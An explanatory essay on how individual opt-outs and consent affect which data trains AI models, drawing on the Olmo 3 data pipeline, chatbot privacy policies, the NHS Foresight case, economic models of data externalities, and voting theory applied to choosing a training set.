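# Combining many people's choices about their data into decisions on training AI models

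## How one person's choice about data reaches a trained model

AI developers train their models on data that many people have produced, such as web pages, photographs, conversations with chatbots, and sometimes medical records. A contributor is a person or organisation whose data a developer uses, or could use, to train a model. Contributors disagree about whether developers should use their data and for what. Laws and company settings mostly handle this disagreement by giving each contributor some say over their own data. It is hard to tell how much control this gives anyone, because training blends all the data together and the effect of one refusal depends on what other people have supplied.

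Economists and social choice theorists (who study rules for turning conflicting preferences into one decision) have worked on parts of this problem. Machine learning researchers have measured how models change when some of the data is missing. Readers need to know how data gets into a model to follow this work.

### A public post

Suppose someone writes a boiler repair guide and posts it on a public forum. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums, blogs and posts among the company's training sources, along with data from partner companies and material from users, researchers and human trainers. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of the training data as trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

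For figures stage by stage, a better record is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and code along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe starting from 104 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, length, repetition and language (the team kept only English) cut these to 38.8 billion. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left, and once the team had also taken out near-copies and repeated passages it had 9.7 billion documents. A classifier then scored each one for quality, the team chose how much of each topic and quality band to use, and 3.15 billion web documents ended up in the training mix. That is about one in eighty of the documents at the start.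 (The classifier's examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, so some people's chats influenced whether other people's web pages got in.)

Removing duplicates can make a refusal ineffective. If the boiler guide sits on five websites, the Olmo team keeps one copy; among near-identical pages, it keeps the one that Common Crawl collected last. If the author gets the guide taken down from one of the five sites before the crawl, this probably changes nothing, because another copy takes its place. The same text can also appear in several datasets, so taking a page out of one would leave it in the others. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a family of small models, lists three widely used collections that all derive from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates within and across the models' data sources took out 11.6% of the tokens, most of them shared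 between those collections.

Pretraining comes next and is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) slightly towards a better guess. In OpenAI's example, a model completing "Instead of turning left, she turned" produces random words at first and "right" or "around" after training. The Olmo 3 mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. A guide of 500 tokens is roughly one part in twelve billion of that. It shifts the same parameters as everybody else's text, so nobody can later look up the guide in the model and delete it.

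OpenAI's statement that its models do not retain copies of their training data seems too strong as a general description. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* that someone using a trained model can sometimes recover data from it, and *MobileLLM-R2* gives memorisation as one reason for removing duplicates.

After pretraining, the Olmo team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material with more mathematics, code and worked questions, then on longer documents. In post-training, the team trained it on example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that reward a correct result. These later sets are much smaller, but Ettinger and colleagues observe that data in the form of tasks and answers tends to have an outsized effect on test results. How much a contributor's data affects the model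 therefore depends a good deal on the training stage that uses it.

### A conversation with a chatbot

Chats can enter training at one of those later stages. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) lists user feedback under post-training, provided users' settings allow it, and describes separating conversations from users' accounts before using them. This separation protects users' identities, but presumably also makes one person's chats harder to find if she changes her mind.

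*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concludes that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, this conclusion rests on a notice in the chat window, because the written policies did not mention AI training. Anthropic, unlike the other five, had trained only on the chats of users who had agreed, but it switched to training by default in September 2025. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations by default a year later. Business customers' data is generally excluded by default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on it unless the organisation asks it to.

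A consumer who objects to training can usually change a setting, though King and colleagues found no clear way to do so in Meta's policies. The setting applies to future conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that "new conversations" will not be used for training after a user opts out. If the user later rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, the whole conversation may still be used. Companies may also store conversations that they don't train on. King and colleagues report that opting out at Anthropic shortens the retention period from five years to thirty days, and EFF notes that even temporary chats with ChatGPT and Claude stay on the companies' servers for thirty days.

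### A medical record

With medical records, the patient is further from the decision. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight to predict health outcomes. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, they trained it inside a secure NHS computing environment on de-identified data (records without names and similar details) from approximately 57 million people in England.

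Patients in England can refuse to share their data in two ways, according to NHS Kent and Medway. One stops a GP surgery (a family doctor's practice) from sharing confidential information for research and planning. The other, the national data opt-out, covers most NHS organisations. For Foresight, DESIblitz reported, the NHS honoured refusals made through GPs but did not apply the national opt-out, on the grounds that the data was de-identified. Patients therefore had no control over the use of their hospital, vaccination and national registry records, as ZME Science pointed out. The campaign group medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the records remain personal data whatever they are called, and that the project worked around patients' choices.

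*Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each GP practice is the legal controller of the records it holds, so the practice's partners decide what to share. Doctors' professional bodies had not known that GP data collected for COVID-19 research was being used to train an AI model, and NHS England paused the project after they complained, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. By then the researchers had already trained a model.

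### Who gives which permission

These choices differ in who makes them and how far they reach, though people often call all of them "opting out". Strictly, an opt-out is a contributor's statement that a developer must not train on data it would use by default. Under an opt-in rule, the developer may use only data from contributors who have agreed beforehand.

| Form of permission or refusal | Who gives it | When it works | What it does not reach |
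|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The contributor | Before any use | Data about the contributor that other people agree to share |
| Opt-out in an account's settings | The account holder | From that day on | Models already trained on earlier data |
| robots.txt, a file telling automated crawlers what they may collect | The site owner | From the next crawl | Copies on other sites and in older archives |
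| Label attached to a single work | The author or rights holder | While the label stays attached | Copies without the label |
| Request for deletion or objection | The person the data is about | After collection, if the company accepts it | Usually, models that have already used the data |

The woman who wrote the boiler guide isn't in the row for robots.txt. She can ask the forum to block a crawler, but the forum's owner decides and may prefer to sell the data. King and colleagues mention press reports that Google has licensed data from Reddit, whose users wrote it. Rasin, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, makes the same point about artists. A painter can block crawlers from her own website and still find her pictures in a training set because someone posted them on Instagram. Labels on individual works would apply wherever the works were posted, but they rely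 on metadata that anyone can remove, and plain text can't hold metadata.

Most of these signals are requests. Folgner (2026), in *Can you stop AI companies from training on what you write?*, reviews the settings on Substack, LinkedIn and Meta and finds that each binds only the companies that choose to honour it, and that none applies retroactively. The law strengthens these requests somewhat, depending on the legal ground a company claims for using personal data. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, explain that consent is the strictest ground under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and that people can withdraw it later. "Legitimate interest" gives companies the most latitude, though individuals have a right to object. OpenAI relies on legitimate interest for the personal information in its training data and judges objections case by case.

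A refusal that arrives after training is hard to honour because the person's data is already blended into the model's parameters. Rasin argues that honouring it fully would mean retraining the model each time somebody opted out. She adds that a model trained on text generated by an earlier model will inherit what the earlier one took from the withdrawn work, which matters more as developers use more generated text. Researchers have looked for methods of "unlearning" that take less computation than retraining and make a trained model behave as if it had never used certain data. For ordinary users, a company still typically cannot remove the influence of their data once it has trained on it, as EFF describes.

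### Contributions that do not add up

Even if every refusal arrived in time and every developer honoured it, one person's choice could still leave the model unchanged. Suppose a model that answers questions about boilers is tested on twelve questions. A and B have each posted the same repair manual, and C has posted a glossary of heating terms. The scores below are invented, and a model trained on no data scores zero.

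| Training data | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A alone | 6 |
| B alone | 6 |
| A and B | 6 |
| C alone | 3 |
| A and C | 12 |
| B and C | 12 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

Suppose a model scores 12 when trained on three contributions: a manual from A, another copy of the same manual from B, and a glossary. If either A or B withdraws, the score stays at 12 because the other copy remains. If both withdraw, only the glossary is left and the score drops to 3, a loss of 9. A contribution's leave-one-out effect is the change in score when the model is retrained without that contribution and nothing else is changed. This effect is zero for both A and B, so adding their effects gives a forecast of no loss if both withdraw, when the actual loss is 9.

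Contributions like these are non-separable: their joint effect on a model differs from the sum of their separate effects. Writing $v(S)$ for the score of a model trained on the data of group $S$, contributions are separable if

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} v(\{i\})$$

for every group $S$. The example breaks this rule in two directions. A and B duplicate each other, so together they score 6 where the sum would be 12. A and C complete each other: separately they are worth 6 and 3, together 12, because three of the questions need both the manual and the glossary. Those three questions are a miniature emergent capability, an ability that no single contribution contains and that arises from several together.

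A therefore has no fixed share in this model. Her withdrawal leaves the score unchanged while B stays, but lowers it by 9 points once B has gone. The Shapley value, a standard way of assigning shares, averages each person's contribution over every order in which the three could have joined. C's withdrawal alone lowers the score from 12 to 6, so a single refusal can matter. Whether a real contributor is more like A or C depends on how many others have supplied something similar. Since 67% of Olmo's filtered web pages turned out to be exact copies, many authors are presumably in A's position.

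"Non-separable" can also mean that one person's data may reveal facts about somebody else. King and Meinhardt give the example of genetic data, which shows biological ties and ethnic identity. A man who uploads his genome therefore discloses something about a sister who refused to upload hers. Economists call this effect on people outside the decision a data externality. It can occur even when each contribution adds a fixed amount to the model's test score, and contributions can interact heavily without exposing anyone. The remedies differ too, because the sister wants protection from an inference about herself, while A, if she objects to boiler-repairing models as such, wants the model to be worse at repairing boilers.

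An opt-out's effect on the person is therefore a separate question from its effect on the model. A patient who keeps her record out of a training set may gain a good deal of privacy even if the model predicts just as well without it. A novelist who hopes her refusal will keep models from writing novels needs evidence about how many others would have to refuse with her and whether developers could find substitutes.

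Another question is who should decide when contributors want incompatible things. Foresight's lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson, argued in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre) that a model meant to benefit all patients, with all conditions, needs training data that covers all of those conditions. medConfidential wants researchers to use only the data of patients who agree. If enough people with a rare disease refuse, the model will work less well for others with that disease, including those who were glad to take part.

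## Economic models of data that reveals things about other people

One person's data often reveals something about other people. An extreme case is a man who uploads his genome and so reveals something about his sister. More commonly, people of the same age, town and occupation tend to like the same restaurants and television programmes, so a company that has data on some of them can guess about the rest. Economists have modelled how this affects the price of data and the people who don't want others to guess about them.

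### A platform that buys data

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a single platform that buys data from a group of users. Each user has a "type", a number that represents her preferences or likely behaviour, and her data is a noisy measure of it. The platform offers each user a price, and the users then decide whether to sell, knowing how closely their types are correlated. The platform uses the data it buys to estimate every user's type, including the types of those who refused to sell.

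The leaked information about user $i$, written $I_i$, is the amount by which the purchased data reduces the platform's mean squared error in estimating her type. Each unit is worth 1 to the platform and costs the user $v_i$ in lost privacy. Adding up the platform's gains and the users' losses gives the total surplus:

$$\sum_i (1 - v_i)\, I_i$$

Prices cancel out of this sum because users receive what the platform pays. If people's data were unrelated, the market would work well. Users with $v_i$ below 1 would sell, users with $v_i$ above 1 would refuse, and nobody's choice would affect anybody else.

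Correlation spoils this in two ways. A sale leaks information about people who did not sell, and the platform owes them nothing for it. It also lowers the price at which they will sell their own data. The least a user will accept is

$$p_i = v_i \times \big(I_i \text{ if she sells} - I_i \text{ if she refuses}\big)$$

and the difference in brackets shrinks as other people sell, because her data has less left to reveal. (Economists call this property submodularity.) Take two users with perfectly correlated types, where the type and the noise each have variance 1. A user who expects the other to refuse wants $v/2$ for her data, but if she expects the other to sell she will take $v/6$. Once the correlation passes about 0.85, the platform pays less for both users' data than it would for one user's.

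Suppose both of these users have $v = 2$, so that each loses twice what the platform gains, and the platform offers each of them 1/3. If one user sells, the other loses 1 even if she refuses, because the platform still learns about her. She also loses 1 if she sells, after the payment, so without some way to coordinate, a user who is sure the other will sell gains nothing by refusing. If both refuse, neither loses anything. Both selling and both refusing are stable outcomes at this price, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that users end up in the one the platform prefers.

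This may explain why people who say they care about privacy give up their data for very little. Refusing to share it may protect them so little that a small payment is enough to make up for the loss. If so, low prices are poor evidence of how much people value privacy.

### Two users, worked through

The clearest case is the paper's opening example, with a number filled in for the second user. Assume that each user's data reveals her type exactly, so full information about one user is one unit. User 1 has $v_1 = 1/2$ and user 2 has $v_2 = 3$.

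If the users' data are independent, the platform buys user 1's data for 1/2, the least she will accept. The platform gains information worth 1, and user 1 loses privacy worth 1/2. User 2 would want 3 for data worth 1 to the platform, so she keeps her data and her privacy. The net gain is 1/2, all of which goes to the platform.

If the two types are almost perfectly correlated, user 1's data also reveals user 2's type, so user 2 has almost nothing left to protect and will sell for close to zero. Once she sells, her data reveals user 1's type, and user 1's price also falls to near zero. The platform gets information worth 2 for almost nothing, while user 1 loses 1/2 and user 2 loses 3, so the net result is $2 - 3.5 = -1.5$. User 2's refusal would not have changed this total, because the platform would have inferred her type from user 1's data.

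Closing the market would have been better here, since with no sales the total is zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever

$$\sum_{v_i > 1} (v_i - 1)\, I_i(\text{low-value users sell}) \;>\; \sum_{v_i \le 1} (1 - v_i)\, I_i(\text{everyone sells})$$

where "low-value users" are those with $v_i$ of 1 or less, who always sell. The left side is the least that the privacy-minded users can lose and the right side is the most that trade in the other users' data can add. In the two-user example, user 1's data leaks $\rho^2$ units about user 2 when the correlation is $\rho$. The condition becomes $2\rho^2 > 1/2$, so a correlation above one half is enough.

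In larger groups it can take much less. The paper's example has two communities of ten people, one with $v = 0.9$ and the other with a higher value. At a correlation of 0.1 between the communities, the first community's data reduces the platform's error about each member of the second by only about 4%. By the condition above, closing the market still raises welfare if the second community has $v = 2.5$. The example somewhat favours closure, because people with $v = 0.9$ create very little surplus by selling. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a data market can do more harm than good, but they do not estimate how often real markets do, and they call for empirical work on how much people value privacy.

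Competition between platforms can help by separating a privacy-minded user from someone whose data reveals information about her. It can also do harm by splitting up users who were happy to share, which loses the benefits of having them on the same platform.

In a 2021 talk, Acemoglu and colleagues cited the well-known case of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which got useful information about some 50 million Facebook users from the 270,000 who had installed an app. This exposed people who had not chosen to install the app, though more directly than through statistical guessing.

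### Sharing through a mediator

Closing the market stops user 1 from making a sale whose only harm is that it exposes user 2. Taxes set separately for each person could prevent the harmful sales and allow the rest, but the tax authority would need to know everyone's $v_i$ and all the correlations. Acemoglu and colleagues instead propose mediated data sharing, in which users give their data to a trusted third party. The third party alters the data before passing it to the platform, so that the platform cannot use it to learn about anyone who refused to share.

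The mediator multiplies the vector of everyone's data $S$ by the inverse of the matrix of covariances between their types, $\tilde S = \Sigma^{-1} S$, and releases only the entries of people who agreed to sell. Each released entry is uncorrelated with every other person's type. In the two-user example, the mediator in effect subtracts from user 1's data the part that user 2's data would have predicted and sends the platform the remainder.

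The remainder contains $1 - \rho^2$ units of information about user 1 and none about user 2. The surplus then works out as follows.

| Correlation between the two users | Who sells in the open market | Surplus, open market | Surplus, mediated sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | User 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | User 1 | −0.78 | 0.18 |
| Almost 1 | Both | −1.5 | Almost 0 |

The surplus with mediation never falls below zero, so mediation is at least as good as closing the market. But it does not restore the original gain of 1/2 when the users are very alike. Acemoglu and colleagues state that the platform still learns as much about the sellers as before, which can't be right in the bottom row. If the two users' types are nearly identical, anything that reveals user 1's type also reveals user 2's, so hiding one type requires hiding both.

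The mediator also needs the refusers' data in order to subtract it. The sister would have to hand over her genome to stop her brother's from exposing her. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme works only if the mediator is fully reliable and people trust it. That condition is hard for any real data intermediary, such as a data trust or cooperative, to meet. They suggest a coarser version that removes correlations between classes of users, which would presumably require less individual detail.

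### Why each payment shrinks as the numbers grow

Platforms have millions of users, which makes the price problem worse. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. People lose from sharing in this model because the producer can set prices more effectively, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people value privacy.

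A consumer who refuses still faces a price based on everyone else's data. The intermediary therefore has to compensate her only for the extra harm that her own data does:

$$m = \tfrac{3}{8}\,\big(G_N - G_{N-1}\big)$$

$G_N$ is the share of the variation in consumers' willingness to pay that the producer can predict from all $N$ people's data, and $G_{N-1}$ is the share he can predict for one consumer from everyone else's data. If half of the variation is common to all consumers and half is personal, consumers know their own tastes, and the producer sees the data without names, then $G_N - G_{N-1} = 1/N$ and each person receives $3/(8N)$. The intermediary therefore pays 3/8 in total whether it buys from ten people or ten million. The producer pays the intermediary $(N+1)/8$, which is about 1.4 for ten people's data and 1.25 million for ten million people's.

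Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version for consumers whose errors about their own tastes are independent. As the number of consumers $N$ grows, the payment to each one tends to zero, total payments stay below a fixed limit, and the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to $N$. If tastes are similar enough, a large dataset can cost less in total than a small one.

The result depends on anonymity. If the producer knows whose data is whose, he can set a personal price, and only the consumer herself can reveal the personal half of her taste. In the example, her payment then settles at 3/16 instead of falling to zero. But the intermediary earns more from anonymised data, so in the model it chooses the arrangement that pays people almost nothing. Anonymising data therefore removes most of users' bargaining power in the model, although companies usually present it as a protection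 for them.

Bergemann and colleagues consider how an intermediary could keep consumers from holding out together. It approaches people one at a time, pays the first for her whole loss, and makes each later offer conditional on earlier acceptances. This secures everyone's agreement without relying on consumers to settle on the intermediary's preferred outcome. Total payments grow no faster than the logarithm of $N$, while revenue still grows in proportion to $N$. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021) models the best way to design such purchases and also finds that correlation lets a buyer pay less, at any market size.

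### A veto over the use of other people's records

In the models so far, a user controls only her own data. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, gives each person a different right, to refuse to let a seller use somebody else's record in setting her price. With this right, individual consent does at least as well as free disclosure or a ban.

In Sun's main example, a retailer discloses something about one of its customers to an insurer, which then revises its beliefs about similar people. A policy is worth either 3 or 1 to a customer. The insurer charges 3 if it thinks the chance that she values the policy at 3 is above one third, and 1 otherwise. People who value the policy at 1 don't buy it at a price of 3, and these lost sales are the social cost.

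The retailer's disclosure can change the prices offered to two people who have never dealt with it. The insurer puts the first person's chance at 31%, so she gets the low price. A quarter of the time, the disclosure raises that estimate to 37.5% and she gets the high price instead. The disclosure therefore lowers the expected surplus (hers and the insurer's together) by 0.16. The second person starts at 35% and faces the high price. Three quarters of the time, the disclosure lowers her estimate to just under a third and she gets the low price, so the disclosure raises expected surplus by 0.50.

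Free disclosure therefore yields a total surplus of about 0.35, and a ban yields zero. If each person can veto the use of the record to set her price, the first vetoes it, the second agrees, and the total surplus is 0.50. A regulator doesn't have to work out who gains, because in this model the choice that is better for a person never lowers the total surplus.

Quite a lot has to be true for this to work:

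- The veto legally binds the insurer. It would otherwise ignore the veto, since using the record raises its profit even on the people it harms.
- Everyone knows how strongly the record bears on each person, and the effect on the insurer's estimate is linear. A veto therefore gives nothing away. If customers knew more than the insurer, refusing might itself be informative.
- The retailer cannot sell the data. It discloses only to win its own customer a discount, which it can charge her for.
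- The insurer has market power. Under full price competition, prices do not respond to what sellers believe about a customer, and there is no externality to correct.
- People suffer only through prices. Someone who dislikes being known, like user 2, does not appear in the model.

Sun's result contradicts Acemoglu and colleagues less than it seems to. They show that controlling their own data does not protect people from inferences. They also briefly suggest letting users decide whether the advertisements and services they receive may be shaped by other people's data, which is close to Sun's veto. This right is quite different from an ordinary opt-out, which would not have helped the sister.

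### From estimating a person to training a general model

These buyers all want to estimate something about particular people. But a developer training a general model mostly wants it to write, program or answer questions, and contributors may object to those abilities even if they don't fear that the model will reveal anything about them.

The argument about low prices also applies when contributions duplicate each other. Suppose A and B, who posted the same boiler manual, both dislike models that can repair boilers, and each would lose some amount for every point the model gains on its test. While B's copy is in the training set, A's leave-one-out effect is zero. Contributing therefore does her no harm, so she would accept almost any payment, and so would B. A developer could buy both manuals for very little, though A and B would both prefer that the model had neither. In practice, developers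 collect much of this material from the web without paying, but the incentive to opt out is just as weak.

The price results of Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each person's data matters less as others share more. This assumption fails when contributions complement each other. C's glossary, for example, adds 3 points on its own but 6 once A has contributed the manual, so if C dislikes the model's ability, she has more reason to withhold the glossary after A contributes. In such cases, neither near-zero prices nor the case for closing the market follows automatically from these models.

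A model trained on a contributor's work can also harm her by competing with it. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) argues that payment can make this harm worse, so even a fair price might not protect a novelist who objects to being replaced.

The largest difference is probably that training data often benefits other people, and contributors have little reason to count those benefits either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) has a definition that allows for both signs. Let $\psi$ describe the effects of the model trained on everyone's data and $\psi_{-n}$ the effects of the model trained without person $n$. The externality of $n$ on person $m$ is then

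$$\theta_m \cdot (\psi - \psi_{-n})$$

where $\theta_m$ describes what $m$ wants. It is positive if $n$'s data moves the model in a direction $m$ likes and negative if $m$ dislikes the change, so the same contribution can help one person and harm another.

When sharing data greatly benefits others, people left to themselves share too little. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) treats leaving one's data in a trained model as a contribution to a public good, the model's accuracy. Each user is tempted to withdraw her data to protect her privacy and rely on others to keep the model accurate, and those who care least about accuracy are the most tempted. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) notes a similar problem in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their raw data. A participant who adds noise to protect sensitive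 information can make the model worse for everyone else.

Bergemann and colleagues describe a case where a market collects too little data. Suppose people differ in how much they need a medical treatment, but all misjudge its risks in the same way. Pooling their data reveals the mistake, so each person can correct for it. If the mistake is large, everyone gains. But one person's data predicts nothing about another's need, so the intermediary cannot buy it cheaply, and no trade happens. The Foresight health model had a similar potential benefit for patients with rare diseases.

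Individual choice can therefore produce too much sharing or too little, and the economist Maximilian Kasy and others cite such externalities as a reason for democratic control of data. The surplus totals in these models do not settle whose preferences should prevail, because they add up gains and losses in money. User 2's objection to a given leak counts six times as much as user 1's because she would pay six times as much to prevent it.

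## Voting theory and the choice of a training set

Voting rules usually count each person once, however much they would pay to get their way. Social choice theorists define such rules, list the properties a good rule should have, and prove which of those properties a single rule can satisfy at the same time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents a strong case for majority rule when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike and both options alike, and lets one voter break a tie by changing their vote. A developer could therefore ask people about each data source separately and settle each question by majority rule, but problems arise when the answers are combined.

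### One town, three datasets

Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a bus operator in a small town each hold a dataset about the residents, with the names removed. A developer wants to train a model that predicts who will need care. No one could identify the residents from any two of the datasets, but anyone with all three could do so by matching the records.

These scores are invented. Each holder values the model at 3 if the developer trains it on one dataset and at 6 if the developer uses two. Handing over a dataset subtracts 4 from its holder's score for lost trust. If the developer uses all three datasets, everyone scores −10. The doctor's scores are below, and the other two holders' scores follow the same pattern.

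| Data in the training set | Doctor's score |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy and bus | 6 |
| Pharmacy only, or bus only | 3 |
| Clinic and one other | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Clinic only | −1 |
| All three | −10 |

Each holder wants exactly two datasets in the training set, preferably the other two people's. Four ways of deciding give four different results:

| Rule | Data used | Holders' scores |
|---|---|---|
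| Each holder decides on their own data | None | 0, 0, 0 |
| Majority vote on each source | All three | −10, −10, −10 |
| Approval ballots turned into shares | One third from each source | −10 each, if the records can be matched |
| Vote on whole packages | Two of the three, chosen by lot | 2, 2 and 6 |

Under individual control, everyone refuses. Contributing improves the model by at most 3 for the doctor and costs her 4, whatever the others do.

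If each holder votes in the source-by-source vote for the two sources in their favourite combination, the pharmacist and the bus operator vote to admit the clinic's data and the doctor votes against. The other two sources also win by two to one, so all three are admitted, which is the result all three voters like least.

Portioning means dividing a fixed total, such as a budget, among several options. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose using it to decide the mix of data in a training set in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. In a simple version, voters tick the sources they accept, and each source gets a share in proportion to its ticks. Here every source gets two ticks, so each makes up a third of the mix. The developer could still protect the residents by drawing each third from different people, so that no one's records could be matched, but the vote doesn't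 require this.

In the package vote, if each holder approves every combination they prefer to using no data, each pair of datasets gets three approvals and each single dataset gets two. The package vote is the only one of the four rules that reliably selects exactly two sources, because only under this rule do holders vote on combinations.

### Every source wins and nobody wanted the result

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1998) describes how the combination that wins item by item can be the one that the fewest people voted for, as in the town's source-by-source vote. This can happen with only three voters and three yes-or-no questions.

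The paradox is generally milder than in the town. Brams and colleagues stress that most voters may accept the winning combination over the alternatives even if it is nobody's first choice. The winning combination does so badly in the town because the holders' preferences are non-separable, meaning that the doctor's view of the bus data depends on what other data goes into the training set. Where contributions to a model are non-separable, people's preferences about them probably will be too.

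The paradox has occurred in real elections. In November 1990, voters in Los Angeles County voted on three environmental bond issues. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, but fewer than 6% of voters had chosen it, while 26% had voted yes to all three and 25% no to all three. The same ballot had 28 statewide propositions, and none of the county's about 1.8 million voters chose the combination that won there. That result is weaker evidence, because 28 propositions allow about 268 million combinations.

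Holding the votes one after another and announcing each result would help in the town, because once two sources were in, all three holders would vote against the last one. The order of the ballot would then largely decide whose data the developer used. But Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) show that voters who think ahead in a sequence of votes can still end up in such paradoxes, and that changing the order cannot completely prevent them.

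Voting on packages of sources avoids the problem but quickly becomes impractical as the number of sources grows. Ten sources make 1,024 packages, and Brams and colleagues think ranking more than about eight could be a burden.

Majorities can also go round in a circle. Suppose that the doctor, if her data has to go in, would rather it went in with the pharmacy's. The pharmacist would rather be paired with the bus operator, and the bus operator with the doctor. Pharmacy and bus then beats clinic and pharmacy by two to one, clinic and pharmacy beats clinic and bus, and clinic and bus beats pharmacy and bus. Nicolas de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can do all of the following:

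- accept any set of preferences and always produce a consistent ranking
- put one option above another whenever everybody prefers it
- rank any two options using only voters' preferences between those two
- avoid making one voter a dictator

### What goes wrong with a right to decide one's own case

Individual control left each holder with 0, although any pair of datasets would have given each of them at least 2. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that conflicts of this kind can arise under any rule that protects individual rights. He showed that no rule can at once accept every set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, give at least two people the final say over something, and avoid cycles.

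In *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, Pattanaik and Xu (2006) explain that a person has "the final say" over two outcomes that differ only in some private matter of hers. This means that if she prefers one of them, society must not choose the other while the first is available.

Sen's own example has a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, and the lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it. Both therefore prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. But if each man decides for himself whether to read it, only the lewd man does.

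The same conflict appears with the datasets:

- The doctor has the final say over the clinic's data. She prefers pharmacy data alone (3) to pharmacy and clinic data together (2).
- The pharmacist has the final say over the pharmacy's data. He prefers no data (0) to pharmacy data alone (−1).
- All three holders prefer pharmacy and clinic data together (2, 2 and 6) to no data (0 each).

Whichever of these outcomes society picks, either it overrides somebody's right or everybody prefers another outcome. An opt-out system puts the rights first, so it ends up with no data.

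Some theorists reply that the problem arises only when people meddle, as the prude and the lewd man do in each other's reading, and that rights and unanimity could be compatible if everyone were tolerant. This reply seems weak for training data. The pharmacist has good reason to care about the clinic's dataset, because it improves a model he uses and could help to expose the town's residents. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a work of economic theory, similarly argues that Sen's condition is sensible for choosing the colour of one's wallpaper, but would make at least two people dictators over some part of state surveillance. A medical record is a difficult case because it is private and also part of something shared.

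The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that individual rights can conflict with one another even without a rule that unanimous preferences must prevail. He gave each person the final say between any two outcomes that differ only in a matter personal to them. An ordinary opt-out is meant to work this way, since each contributor can opt in or out regardless of what others have done.

Suppose two rival novelists, Anna and Bea, have such rights over their books. Anna wants to do whatever Bea does, because she would prefer that neither took part but fears being left out if Bea is in. Bea wants to do the opposite of Anna. If Anna is in, Bea wants to advertise herself as the one who refused, and if Anna is out, Bea wants to be the only one of the two in the training set. If both are in, Bea uses her right to withdraw. Anna then withdraws too, so Bea goes back in, and Anna follows. No training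 set respects both rights, because in each case one of the two would use her right to change it.

Pattanaik and Xu describe another conception of rights, in which rights specify what people may do and what others must not do to them, and the outcome follows from everyone's actions. An opt-out fits this conception well, since the contributor may refuse and, if she does, the developer must not train on her data. On this view, the town example involves no contradiction, because all three holders exercise their rights, even though they get a poor result.

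They could also bargain. The doctor could promise to contribute if the pharmacist does, and if the pharmacist accepts, both scores rise from 0 to 2. An ordinary opt-out setting doesn't let people make their consent conditional on someone else's. Even if it did, each holder might refuse, hoping to be the one who contributes nothing and scores 6.

### Voting on the composition of the data

Bachmann and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to have preferences about single data points and more likely to care about a dataset's overall composition, or about properties such as low bias and proportional representation. They therefore avoid asking about individual contributions.

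In one scheme, organisers divide the data into types, for example by source, medium or subject. Voters say what mix they want, and a portioning rule combines their answers into one distribution. A developer can use this as a target for collecting data or as weights for data it already has. Voters can also name types they want excluded, since people disagree about what counts as harmful.

Voting on the mix of training data suits many disputes better than an opt-out does. Someone who thinks that a model relies too heavily on American news sites can't do much about it by withdrawing her own posts, but she can vote for a different mix. The claim about what people care about is an assumption, though, because the work is conceptual and includes no study of actual voters. It seems right about strangers' data, but people have much more definite views about their own medical records or photographs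 of their children.

A woman might object to the use of one record, which describes her stay in a psychiatric hospital. If enough people objected to the use of psychiatric records in general, a vote could exclude them all. But if 10,000 people vote, the rule averages their answers, and everyone else wants psychiatric records to make up 5% of the data, her vote for zero lowers the share only to 4.9995%. Her record is then about as likely to be included as before. She may not even object to the 5%, since she objects to the use of one record and the vote is about the whole type.

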